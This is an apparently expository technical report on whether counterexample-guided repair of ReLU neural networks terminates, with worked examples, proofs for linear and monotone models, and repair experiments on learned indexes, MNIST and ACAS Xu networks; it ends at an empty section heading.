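# Does Counterexample-Guided Repair of ReLU Networks Terminate Because Their Linear Regions Are Finite?

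## The repair loop and the argument from finitely many regions

Counterexample-guided repair changes a trained neural network until it provably meets a stated requirement. A program called a verifier searches for an input on which the network breaks the requirement. If it finds one, a second program adjusts the network's parameters (its weights and biases) so that the network gives an acceptable output for that input, and the verifier searches again. The cycle ends when the verifier proves that no bad input remains. Engineers want such proofs where a wrong output could kill people. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

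The repair loop may not end, because each adjustment can create new bad inputs elsewhere and the verifier has infinitely many inputs to choose from. But there is a simple reason to expect it to end for ReLU networks, the most widely studied kind. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each, so the loop should eventually run out of regions where a violation can occur. Whether this argument is sound depends on what stays fixed while the parameters change.

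### Activation patterns, linear regions and vertices

A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, and each hidden layer then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), to every result. When a neuron's input z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The activation pattern of an input is the record of which neurons are on and which are off.

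Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) give an example small enough to follow by hand in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their network N₁ has one input x, one output and three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and they consider inputs from −1 to 2. Only h₁ is on between −1 and 0, only h₂ is on between 0 and 1, and both h₂ and h₃ are on between 1 and 2. The intervals [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2] are the network's linear regions. When they are on, h₂ contributes −x to the output and h₃ contributes x − 1, so the output is −x on [0, 1] and −x + (x − 1) = −1 on [1, 2].

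The same thing happens with many inputs and many layers. For a fixed activation pattern, every neuron that is off outputs zero and every neuron that is on outputs its input unchanged, so each neuron's input is an affine function of x. The condition that a neuron is on, or off, is then a linear inequality in x. The inputs that share a pattern satisfy finitely many of these inequalities, so they form a polytope, a flat-sided body that in one dimension is an interval. The whole network is one affine function on that polytope.

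Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Under the finest definition, N₁ has a fourth region, the single point 0, where all three neurons output zero. In this report, a linear region includes its boundary, so neighbouring regions share an edge, and an isolated point like this one is part of its neighbours and is not counted separately. Stargalla and colleagues show that none of the six counts exceeds the number of activation patterns, which is at most 2^N for a network with N neurons, so the number of regions is finite under every definition.

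Requirements usually cover only part of the input space. The vertices are the corners of the regions once the regions are restricted to that part. If the requirement covers inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, the regions of N₁ shrink to [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5], and the vertices are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) is the main theoretical study of whether repair terminates, and this section uses its vocabulary for stating requirements. A specification requires every input in a given input set to produce an output in a given output set. The paper allows several such requirements at once, but one is enough to describe the loop. The input set is typically a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable.

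The satisfaction value g(θ, x) expresses the demand as a number computed from the network's output on input x with parameters θ. It is negative exactly when the output falls outside the permitted set. A counterexample is an input in the input set for which g(θ, x) is negative.

Sotoudeh and Thakur require their network's output to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. N₁ already satisfies the upper limit, so only the lower one needs considering. The output plus 0.8 can serve as the satisfaction value. It falls from 0.3 at x = 0.5 to −0.2 at x = 1 and stays there up to x = 1.5, so every input in the interval above 0.8 is a counterexample.

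Boetius and colleagues use "verifier" for a tool that reports only genuine counterexamples and always finds one if any exists. If a verifier finds none, the specification holds. Falsifiers are faster search tools that may miss counterexamples, so they cannot prove that a network is safe.

Verifiers differ in which counterexample they return. An optimal verifier returns an input with the lowest satisfaction value, called a most-violating counterexample. An early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds. On N₁, an optimal verifier must return a point in [1, 1.5], where the satisfaction value is −0.2, while an early-exit verifier might return 0.9, where the value is only −0.1. Either counterexample shows that the network is unsafe, but they can lead to different repairs.

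### The loop as two optimisation problems

Boetius and colleagues describe the repair loop as two minimisation problems solved in turn. Suppose the verifier has so far returned the counterexamples x₁, …, xₖ. Counterexample removal solves

minimise J(θ) over θ, subject to g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, k.

The objective J(θ) measures what the repair should preserve. It may be the training loss, or the distance between the new parameters and the original ones. Verification then holds the resulting θ fixed and solves

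minimise g(θ, x) over all x in the input set.

If the minimum is zero or more, the loop stops. If it is negative, the minimising input becomes xₖ₊₁, the removal problem gains one more constraint, and another round begins. The first round has no counterexamples yet, so removal only minimises J.

For example, suppose that repair of N₁ may change only a constant b added to the output, and that J is the size of the change, |b|. The first round gives b = 0. The verifier then returns, say, x = 1, where the satisfaction value is −0.2. Removal now has to minimise |b| subject to b − 0.2 ≥ 0, which gives b = 0.2. The output is then −0.8 everywhere on [1, 1.5] and higher on the rest of the input set, so the lowest satisfaction value is exactly zero and the loop stops in its second round.

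Restoring the upper limit of −0.4 changes the outcome. With b = 0.2, the output at x = 0.5 is −0.3, which is too high, so the verifier returns 0.5. Removing both counterexamples now requires b to be at least 0.2 and at most 0.1, which is impossible. This too is a definite answer, because any repair of the whole interval would also repair these two inputs. Changing b alone therefore cannot repair the network, and some other parameter has to change. The termination question concerns runs in which every removal problem has a solution but the verifier keeps finding counterexamples.

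Behind both problems stands the one that the user actually wants solved:

minimise J(θ) over θ, subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set.

This full repair problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each input. In optimisation theory, it is called a robust optimisation problem, and a version that keeps only finitely many of the constraints is called a scenario problem. The loop tries to solve the robust problem by solving a sequence of scenario problems, each with more constraints than the last.

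Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop stops, its answer solves the full problem. When verification succeeds, the current θ satisfies the constraint for every input, so it is admissible for the full problem. It also minimises J subject to the constraints collected so far. Every θ admissible for the full problem satisfies those constraints too, so none can have a lower J. The argument also holds if θ is only a local minimiser, which is the best that most training methods can be expected to find.

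If the loop stops, its repair minimises the objective among all valid repairs, provided that the removal step finds a minimiser and the final verification is conclusive. This result does not depend on ReLUs, linear regions or the choice of verifier. Whether the loop stops remains open.

Practical tools often solve the removal problem only approximately. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes current repair tools as searching over weights by linear programming or gradient descent, with a verifier in the loop, and then rounding the result. Some tools add corrected counterexamples to the training data instead of imposing constraints. This difference matters for whether an old counterexample can return.

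### Why verifying one network always ends

The finite number of linear regions guarantees that each individual round of the loop ends, even though each round searches over infinitely many inputs.

With θ fixed, a verifier can go through the 2^N possible patterns one at a time. For each pattern, the network is an affine function on a region defined by linear inequalities. If the satisfaction value is affine in the output and the input set is a polytope, minimising that value over the region is a linear program, which standard solvers finish in finitely many steps. Many patterns belong to no input, and the solver detects this because their inequalities contradict one another. After 2^N linear programs, the verifier returns the smallest of the minima it found.

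There are 2³ = 8 programs for N₁ and the lower limit. Six are infeasible on [0.5, 1.5], since h₁ is off and h₂ is on throughout that interval. Of the remaining two patterns, the one with h₂ alone gives a minimum of −0.2 at x = 1, and the one with h₂ and h₃ gives −0.2 everywhere on [1, 1.5].

Real verifiers avoid listing all the patterns in advance. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual scheme. The verifier first gives a solver only the linear part of the problem, leaving out the ReLU constraints. If this problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks one neuron, splits the problem into a case where the neuron is on and a case where it is off, and treats each case in the same way. The splits form a tree, and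 since each neuron can be split at most once on any path, no path is longer than N.

The case splits make the search finite. To prove that *Reluplex* (2017), an early and influential verifier for ReLU networks, is complete, Katz and colleagues give a strategy that leaves every ReLU fixed as active or inactive at each leaf of the search tree. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that without case splitting the method may run forever, because the solver can repair a violated ReLU and thereby violate a bound on some variable, then repair the bound and violate the ReLU again.

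Modern verifiers still rely on this principle, but they combine splitting with quickly estimated bounds on each neuron's input, which often rule out whole branches. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the search ends when it reaches a leaf containing a counterexample or has shown that no explored leaf contains one. Xu and colleagues prove completeness for this family of verifiers in *Fast and Complete* (2020). They consider the worst case, in which the verifier has split every neuron that could be either active or inactive over the input set and solves a linear program to discard the empty leaves.

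Because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, an algorithm can find all its counterexamples by listing every region that contains one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the exponential bound on the number of regions to justify this listing.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that complete verification gives a definite yes or no if it has enough time, but that the problem is NP-hard. The guarantee is only that the search on a single network ends. The repair loop produces a new network in every round, so the sequence of searches could still go on forever.

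### The argument for the whole loop

Counterexample-guided methods came to neural networks from program synthesis, where a computer writes a program to meet a specification and a checker returns inputs on which the program fails. Termination results in program synthesis depend on the input domain being finite. If every new program must handle all earlier failing inputs correctly, no input can fail twice, so the checker eventually runs out of inputs to return. Boetius and colleagues point out that these results do not carry over to network repair, because a box of real-valued inputs is infinite.

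Linear regions seem to make up for this. An affine function on a bounded polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the verifier can ignore the interior of every region and look only at vertices. There are finitely many of those. The argument that the loop must terminate then has four premises:

1. Each network that the loop produces has finitely many linear regions.
2. The worst violation lies at a vertex of one of these regions.
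3. A counterexample, once removed, cannot return.
4. The list of candidate vertices is the same in every round.

Let the list contain K vertices. As long as the network violates the specification, the verifier returns a vertex from the list and never repeats one. After K counterexamples the list is exhausted, so verification succeeds in round K + 1 at the latest.

The first premise holds. Retraining changes the parameters but not the number of neurons, so the limit of 2^N patterns applies to every network in the sequence.

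The claim about vertices is true when the input set is a bounded polytope and the satisfaction value is affine, as in many applications. It also requires an optimal verifier, because an early-exit verifier may return a point that is not a vertex, such as 0.9 in the example. When several inputs tie for the worst violation, the optimal verifier must choose a vertex. On N₁, for example, the input 1.2 violates the lower limit by as much as the vertices 1 and 1.5 do. This requirement is mild because the tied inputs always include a vertex.

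Whether removed counterexamples stay removed depends on the removal step. In the formulation of Boetius and colleagues they do, because every counterexample found so far remains a constraint that all later solutions must satisfy. Methods that work through the training data don't guarantee this. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, correct each counterexample, add it to the data with further points sampled around it, and train a new network from random initial weights. The procedure doesn't force the new network to fit the corrected points, so an old counterexample could reappear. Still, all 30 runs they report, on networks that score how suitable household actions are for a robot, ended with a certified network. The quickest took 2 rounds, and the slowest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours.

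The dispute is mainly over the fourth premise, which is easy to confuse with the first because the list of possible activation patterns is the same in every round. A pattern only records which neurons are on, whereas a vertex is a point in the input space whose position depends on parameters that repair can change. So although each network has finitely many vertices, the whole sequence of networks may have infinitely many. If each round brings even one new vertex, the verifier may never have to repeat a counterexample, and the bound of K + 1 rounds no longer follows.

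For full retraining, where all the parameters may change, the four-premise argument is best treated as a natural inference, not as any particular author's claim. Those who have written about termination in that setting are more careful. Zavatteri and colleagues say that their loop may run forever because a network has uncountably many possible inputs, but they use results from statistical learning theory to argue that it terminates with high probability. They believe that for some kinds of requirement the number of rounds depends on the network's expressiveness and the requirement's size, but they leave the proof to future work.

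Boetius and colleagues list termination for neural networks with bounded input sets, the usual case in practice, as unresolved. They prove termination for simpler models but explain that the proofs do not extend to neural networks, because the worst input may lie anywhere in the input set and may move when the parameters change.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) treat the missing guarantee as a reason to choose a different design. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, they write that methods which repair a controller by fine-tuning its network give up any guarantee of termination or progress, citing Boetius and colleagues. They prove that their own procedure terminates for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each. A repair can change the action in a cell but not the cells themselves.

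## Linear models: where the finite argument is a theorem

The argument from finitely many regions needs a list of candidate vertices that stays the same while the parameters change, and linear models provide one. A linear regression model computes w·x + b for input x. It has no ReLUs, so a single linear region covers the whole input space, whatever the values of w and b. When the specification restricts that region to an input set, the vertices are the corners of the input set. The specification fixes these corners, so retraining cannot move them.

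Boetius and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem with two conditions. The satisfaction value g(θ, x) must be affine in x for every choice of the parameters θ, and the input set must be a bounded polytope. The theorem does not restrict how g depends on θ or which objective J the removal step minimises. It therefore covers linear regression and linear support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary). It also covers deep linear networks, which stack layers of affine maps with no activation functions between them, because the output of such a network is a polynomial in its weights but still affine in x.

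Under these conditions, a loop with an optimal verifier solves the full repair problem in finitely many rounds if each removal problem has a solution and the removal step finds it.

### Why the loop must stop

Let v₁, …, v_K be the vertices of the input set. Every point x of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, with weights λ₁, …, λ_K that are never negative and add up to 1. An affine function turns a weighted average of points into the same weighted average of values:

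g(θ, x) = λ₁ g(θ, v₁) + … + λ_K g(θ, v_K).

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so for every θ, no input has a lower satisfaction value than the worst vertex. The worst violation in every round therefore occurs at one of the same K vertices.

Suppose the verifier returns a vertex v that it returned in an earlier round. The removal step found the current θ under the constraint g(θ, v) ≥ 0, so the satisfaction value at v is at least zero. Since v is the input with the lowest value, the value is at least zero on the whole input set, so the specification holds and the loop stops.

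Each failed verification therefore yields a new vertex, so the limit of K + 1 rounds from the four-premise argument holds for these models. Boetius and colleagues state only that the number of rounds is finite, but the limit follows directly from their proof.

A small example reaches the bound. The model is ax + b on inputs from −1 to 1, and its output must be at least 1. The original parameters are a = 1 and b = −1, and J is the squared distance from them. The satisfaction value is ax + b − 1, and the input set has two vertices, −1 and 1.

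- In round 1 the model is x − 1. The lowest satisfaction value is −3, at x = −1.
- Removal adds the constraint b − a ≥ 1. The nearest parameters that satisfy it are a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. The output at −1 is now exactly 1, but the output at 1 is 0, so the verifier returns x = 1.
- Removal adds a + b ≥ 1. The nearest parameters that satisfy both constraints are a = 0 and b = 1. The output is 1 everywhere, and the third verification succeeds.

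The proof works because the loop can only use up a finite list that exists before the first round. Kresse and colleagues prove termination for controllers with fixed cells in a similar way. With finitely many actions and a finite time horizon, their procedure can generate only finitely many candidate boxes of losing states, and the set of states it has marked as losing can only grow.

### Ties between inputs

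The four-premise argument relied on a rule that the verifier chooses a vertex when several inputs tie for the worst violation. The published proof does not address ties, but the theorem holds without this rule.

The missing step uses the polytope's faces. Here, the faces of a cube are its 8 corners, 12 edges, 6 square sides and the cube itself. Every point of a polytope lies strictly inside exactly one face, if a corner counts as lying inside itself.

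Suppose the verifier returns a point q strictly inside a face F. Then g(θ, ·) must be constant on F. If it varied, it would fall in some direction along F, and because q is not on the boundary of F, a small step from q in that direction would reach a lower value. Now suppose the verifier returned a point p inside the same face in an earlier round. The current parameters satisfy g(θ, p) ≥ 0, and g is constant on F, so g(θ, q) ≥ 0 as well. Therefore q is not a counterexample, and the loop stops.

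Each face can therefore yield at most one counterexample, and a polytope has finitely many faces, so the loop still terminates, though with a looser bound. An interval has two vertices but three faces, so the limit rises from three verifications to four. Both versions of the argument hold only if the verifier is optimal. With arbitrary counterexamples, even a linear model's loop can run forever, as a later section explains.

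The finite argument depends on the flat sides of the input set as much as on the linearity of the model. On a disc, a nonconstant affine function is lowest at a single point on the rim, and any change in the function's direction moves that point. Every point on the rim is the worst input for some parameters, so there are infinitely many candidates.

The same problem arises in robust linear programming, where uncertain coefficients take the place of inputs and the cutting-plane method takes the place of the repair loop. *On the convergence of cutting-plane methods for robust optimization* (Mínguez and Casero-Alonso, 2019) states that convergence is guaranteed for uncertainty sets with flat sides, but that earlier theory did not guarantee finite termination for ellipsoids. The paper proves that the method also terminates for ellipsoids if it accepts solutions whose remaining violation is within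 a tolerance.

### Single neurons

A single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), is no longer affine. It has two linear regions, one where it is on and one where it is off, and the border between them moves when w or b changes. Boetius and colleagues prove that repair terminates here because the worst input is still at a corner of the input set, so termination does not depend on the regions being fixed.

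Their second theorem requires the input set to be a box and replaces linearity with a weaker condition. The satisfaction value must be continuous and element-wise monotone in x, meaning that as one input variable increases and the others stay fixed, the value never rises in one part of the range and falls in another. The direction may depend on the other variables. For example, x₁x₂ rises with x₁ when x₂ is positive and falls when x₂ is negative. ReLU neurons meet the condition, as do sigmoid neurons, which pass w·x + b through a smooth S-shaped curve. A linear classifier is a single sigmoid neuron, so the theorem covers it.

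We start from any input with the lowest satisfaction value, which exists because the function is continuous and the box is closed and bounded. Because g is monotone in the first input variable, we can keep the others fixed and move that variable to one of its limits without increasing g. We then do the same with each remaining variable in turn. Every variable is then at one of its limits, so the point is a corner of the box. The satisfaction value started at its minimum and never increased, so this corner is also a worst input. The rest of the argument is the same as for linear models.

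If the input set is not a box, an element-wise monotone function may have its worst input away from the corners. For example, the function −x₁x₂ is element-wise monotone on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is zero at all three corners, but its lowest value is −1/4, at the midpoint of the slanted side. A single neuron still has a worst input at a corner of any bounded polytope, because its output only rises or only falls with w·x + b, which is affine.

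This theorem needs a rule for ties between worst inputs. Boetius and colleagues assume that the loop chooses a vertex whenever one is among the worst inputs. The argument from faces cannot replace this assumption, because a ReLU neuron can be constant on part of a face and vary on the rest. Consider the neuron max(0, x − t) on inputs from 0 to 1, with t = 0.9 at first and a required output of at least 0.1. Every input up to 0.9 gives the output 0, so they all tie. If the verifier returns 0.5, the smallest repair lowers t to 0.4. The verifier may then return 0.2, which lowers t to 0.1, and then 0.05. All three counterexamples lie strictly inside the same face, the interval itself. This loop still ends soon afterwards, but counting faces no longer proves that it must. A verifier that follows the vertex rule returns 0 in the first round, and a single repair to t = −0.1 is enough.

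Given any worst input, the verifier can apply the rule by evaluating g with the first variable at each of its two limits, keeping the limit that gives the lower value, and continuing with the next variable. This takes only 2n evaluations for n variables.

### What a hidden layer changes

Both proofs fail for a network with just two ReLU neurons in a hidden layer. The sum max(0, x − t) + max(0, t − x) equals |x − t|, which falls until x reaches t and then rises. If t = 0.3 and the input set is [−1, 1], the minimum is at 0.3, strictly inside the interval. This point is a vertex of a linear region but not of the input set. Because t is a parameter of the network, retraining can move the point anywhere.

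Some networks with hidden layers still have their worst inputs at the corners. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, list cases in which a program can find the worst input exactly. In one, the inputs form a polytope and the violation is a convex function of the input, which here means that g is concave in x. A concave function at a weighted average of points is at least the weighted average of its values at those points, so the first step of the linear proof still holds, with "at least" in place of "equals". The argument from faces also holds, because a concave function that reaches its minimum over a face strictly inside that face is constant on it.

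An example is a network with one hidden layer and output weights that are all negative or zero, required to keep its output above some limit. Each ReLU is convex, so the output, which is a constant minus nonnegative multiples of ReLUs, is concave. The loop terminates for such a network if repair never makes an output weight positive. If the limit were an upper one, g would be convex, and the worst input could again lie in the interior. This argument therefore does not guarantee termination for a requirement with both limits.

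### Repairing a database index without a loop

Boetius and colleagues also use their first theorem to build a repair method. If the worst input is always at one of a few known vertices, the repair problem can include a constraint for every vertex from the start, so the method doesn't need to discover them one at a time.

They test the idea on learned indexes. A database index gives the storage position of the record with a given key, and a learned index predicts this position with trained models instead of a search tree. *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems* (Tan, Zhu and Guo, 2021) studies an index for 190,000 integer keys between 0 and 1 million. A small neural network picks one of ten linear regression models, and that model predicts the position.

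The specification limits the error for absent keys as well as stored ones, because a search for a range of keys may begin or end at a key not in the database. If the keys 2, 8 and 14 are at positions 0, 1 and 2, the model must predict a position within ε of 1 for every key strictly between 2 and 14. Each linear model must meet about 19,000 such requirements.

The input set of each requirement is an interval, here from 3 to 13, and the prediction is a straight line, so an upper or lower limit on the prediction holds on the whole interval if it holds at 3 and at 13. Each limit therefore needs only two inequalities. One model has roughly 76,000 inequalities in two unknowns, the slope and intercept of the line.

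All the inequalities are linear in these two unknowns, and the objective, the mean squared error of the predictions, is a convex quadratic. The repair problem is therefore a quadratic program, which standard solvers solve to the global optimum. This requires the model to be linear in its parameters as well as in its input. For a deep linear network, there would still be finitely many constraints, but they would be much harder to solve.

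Boetius and colleagues built ten such indexes with random keys, which gave them 100 linear models. They compared quadratic programming with two counterexample-guided methods, Ouroboros and SpecRepair. Ouroboros is the loop that Tan and colleagues designed. SpecRepair removes counterexamples by adding terms to the training loss that penalize violations. The success rates include models that met the specification before repair.

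| Method | Success at ε = 100 | Success at ε = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

Quadratic programming fails only when no straight line satisfies the constraints, which include a 0.01-position margin for rounding errors. So in the 28 cases where it failed at the stricter bound, no linear model can meet the specification. Of the 72 models that could meet it, SpecRepair failed to repair 14 and Ouroboros failed to repair 42.

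These gaps are consistent with the termination theorem. The experiment stopped SpecRepair after two repair steps and Ouroboros after five, while the theorem allows up to 76,001 verifications for a model with 76,000 vertex constraints. The theorem also doesn't cover Ouroboros, because Ouroboros adds corrected counterexamples to the training data and refits the line. One extra point among thousands hardly moves a least-squares line, so the same violation can remain after the repair.

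Tan and colleagues' original results are consistent with this. Six of their ten linear models met the bound of 100 without retraining. The other four never met it, despite several rounds of retraining each. Three of them passed only after the researchers relaxed the bound to 150, and the fourth passed only at 200, after 13 rounds of retraining. Tan and colleagues ask whether their system could detect that a specification is too strict and so avoid wasted retraining. For linear models, quadratic programming can detect this, because the solver reports when the constraints contradict one another.

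Checking only the ends of an interval also works for any model whose prediction never decreases as the key grows. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that recent learned indexes use piecewise linear or other monotonic models because neural networks give no guarantee for absent keys. These models work well with single-number keys but have difficulty with multidimensional ones.

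### Boxes with many inputs

An interval has two vertices, but a box with n input variables has 2ⁿ, because each variable can be at its lower or upper limit. The bound on the number of verifications is then 2ⁿ + 1, or 3ⁿ + 1 if the verifier may return any tied input. The first formula gives 33 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image. So the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs even for a model with one linear region.

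The loop may need far fewer rounds, since it adds a constraint only for a vertex that the verifier returns. *Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions* (2015) recommends cutting planes because the number of vertices of a box grows too fast to list them all, and the method adds only some of them.

For a linear model, there is also a way to avoid the vertices altogether. Suppose that the satisfaction value is w·x + b and that each input xᵢ ranges from cᵢ − rᵢ to cᵢ + rᵢ. The worst corner has xᵢ at its lower limit where wᵢ is positive and at its upper limit where wᵢ is negative, so the lowest satisfaction value is

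w·c + b − (r₁|w₁| + … + rₙ|wₙ|).

A verifier can compute this in one pass over the weights. A repair method can require it to be at least zero by replacing each |wᵢ| with a new variable uᵢ and adding the constraints uᵢ ≥ wᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −wᵢ. This takes 2n + 1 linear inequalities instead of 2ⁿ. Mutapcic and Boyd describe a version for any polytope, which uses the dual of the verifier's linear program to turn the robust problem into one large optimisation problem.

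Citing a computational study by Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin (2016), Mínguez and Casero-Alonso report that neither using cutting planes nor solving a single reformulated problem is consistently faster.

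## Freezing the regions so that the argument holds for deep networks

In a network with hidden layers, the worst input may be a vertex of a linear region inside the input set, and retraining can move that vertex. Several repair methods prevent this by restricting what repair may change. If repair does not change any parameter that affects the boundaries between regions, the regions are frozen. Each round of the repair loop works with the same finite list of vertices, so the fourth premise of the termination argument holds for deep networks too.

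### Repairing only the last layer

The simplest restriction is to change only the last layer. In most ReLU networks this layer is an affine map with no ReLU after it, so the output is

f(x) = V h(x) + c,

where h(x) lists the outputs of the last hidden layer, V holds the last layer's weights and c its biases. V and c have no influence on which hidden neurons are on, so changing them cannot move a region. At any fixed input, h(x) is a fixed list of numbers, and the output is therefore linear in V and c.

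The network N₁ from the first section, whose output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], shows how this works. On this interval h₂ outputs x, and h₃ outputs x − 1 once x exceeds 1. If v₂ and v₃ are the weights from h₂ and h₃ to the output, the outputs at the vertices 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are

0.5v₂ + c, v₂ + c and 1.5v₂ + 0.5v₃ + c.

The original values are v₂ = −1, v₃ = 1 and c = 0. Raising v₂ to −0.8 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which all meet the requirement. No smaller total change would work, because the output at 1 has to rise by 0.2.

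Sotoudeh and Thakur credit Goldberger and colleagues (2020) with observing that last-layer repair is a linear program. Repairing a single hidden layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard. However, last-layer repair can only recombine the values h(x) that the last hidden layer already computes, so two inputs with the same h(x) will have the same output after any such repair.

### Decoupled networks

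Changing a weight in an earlier layer can move the boundaries between regions as well as change what the network computes within each region. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by giving the network two copies of its weights.

The activation copy runs as an ordinary ReLU network and is used only to record which neurons are on. The value copy receives the same input and computes the output. Each of its neurons passes its input on unchanged if its counterpart in the activation copy is on, whatever the sign of that input, and outputs zero if the counterpart is off. Both copies start with the original weights, so the decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. Repair then changes only the value copy.

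Two properties follow. Let V₁, …, V_L be the weight matrices of the value copy, with each bias written as a weight on a constant input of 1. For an input x, let Dᵢ(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer i that is on in the activation copy and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The output is then

F(x) = V_L D_{L−1}(x) V_{L−1} … D₁(x) V₁ x.

The matrices Dᵢ(x) depend only on the activation copy, which repair does not change. Within one linear region of the original network they are constant, so F is a product of constant matrices applied to x, and therefore affine. F stays affine on each of these regions however much repair changes the value copy.

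For a fixed input x, changing a single layer of the value copy from Vⱼ to Vⱼ + Δ changes the output by PΔq, where P is the fixed matrix to the left of Vⱼ in the product and q is the fixed vector to the right. This change is linear in Δ. If two layers changed at once, the regions would still stay where they are, but the output change would no longer be linear because the two unknown changes would multiply each other.

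With these properties, a requirement on infinitely many inputs becomes a finite set of linear inequalities. Suppose the input and output sets are both polytopes. The region boundaries cut the input set into smaller polytopes, and F is affine on each. An affine function maps a polytope into the output set exactly when it maps every vertex there. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these vertices key points. At each key point the output is linear in Δ, so a linear program can search for the smallest Δ that meets the requirement at all of them. They prove that the program either returns the smallest sufficient change to the chosen layer of the value copy or determines that no change to that layer is enough.

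### Four key points and one weight

Sotoudeh and Thakur apply this to the first layer of N₁ with the same requirement. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes in the weights from x to h₂ and h₃, and let Δ₄ be the change in the bias of h₃.

| Key point | Output after repair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| 1, from the left | −1 − Δ₂ |
| 1, from the right | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| 1.5 | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

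The input 1 appears twice because a decoupled network's output may jump there. The activation copy switches h₃ on at 1, but the repaired value copy may give h₃ a nonzero input at that point.

The upper limit at 0.5 requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the lower limit at 1 from the left requires it to be at most −0.2, so Δ₂ must be −0.2. The other two changes can be zero, which makes this single weight change the smallest repair. The output falls from −0.4 at 0.5 to −0.8 at 1, then rises to −0.7 at 1.5. In this small case, the last-layer repair above produces the same function.

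A repair loop would also find this answer. The satisfaction value for two limits is the smaller of two affine functions of x, so it is concave on each region and the worst violation is still at a key point. Because the list of key points never changes, the bound from the four-premise argument holds, and the loop needs at most five verifications for four key points, provided that the verifier returns a worst key point and reports which side of a boundary it is on.

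The number of rounds depends on the order in which the verifier returns counterexamples. Before any repair, the output is −1 at 1.5 and as the input approaches 1 from either side, so these three key points tie for the worst violation. If the verifier returns 1 from the left, the smallest correction is Δ₂ = −0.2, and the next verification succeeds. If it returns 1.5, one of the smallest corrections is Δ₃ = 2/15. This raises the output at 1.5 to −0.8 but leaves it at −1 as the input approaches 1 from the left, so the loop needs another round.

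The same reasoning applies to any decoupled network, even if repair changes every layer of the value copy, as long as the removal step can solve the resulting problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest either using quadratic programming to repair several layers at once or repairing one layer after another.

But a user who has listed the key points does not need the loop, because the repair problem can include every constraint from the start, as with the learned indexes in the previous section. The loop is useful only when there are too many key points to list and a verifier can find the worst one without listing them.

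Solving the linear program takes time polynomial in the number of key points. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* gives much higher upper bounds for the unrestricted problem of deciding whether changing at most k parameters can repair a network. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. If they can be any real numbers, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, the class of questions about whether some real parameters satisfy polynomial conditions for all real inputs. The paper conjectures that neither bound can be improved.

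### Lines between images and slices of an aircraft's input space

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested polytope repair on two networks. One reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has 88,010 parameters. It classified 96.5% of clean test images correctly but only about 20% of images with artificial fog. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space, and the straight line from a clean image to its foggy version contains every intermediate amount of fog. The repaired network had to give every image on that line the clean image's label.

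One hundred such lines produced 16,024 key points. Each region on a line has two endpoints, so an average line crossed about 80 regions. Finding the regions took one second. Repairing the last layer took 18.4 seconds in total, while repairing the layer before it took almost 11 minutes, nearly all of it in the linear programming solver. The last-layer repair raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5% to 65.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.9 percentage points. Repairing the earlier layer lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.4 points but raised it slightly less on foggy images.

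The other network was an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and 13,350 parameters that violates a known safety property. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten two-dimensional slices of the input space that contained violations. These slices had more than 150,000 key points, and the repair took 21.2 seconds, including 1.5 seconds to find the regions and 7 seconds to solve the linear program. The property permits either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express an either-or choice, so at each key point they required the repaired network to give whichever of the two the original network had scored higher.

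For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the ACAS Xu network by gradient descent on points sampled from the slices. The original network was wrong on only 3 of the sampled points. After more than an hour of fine-tuning, it was wrong on 181 of them, and also on 650 of 5,466 other inputs that it had handled correctly before. The network repaired by the linear program was still correct on all 5,466.

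### What frozen regions cost

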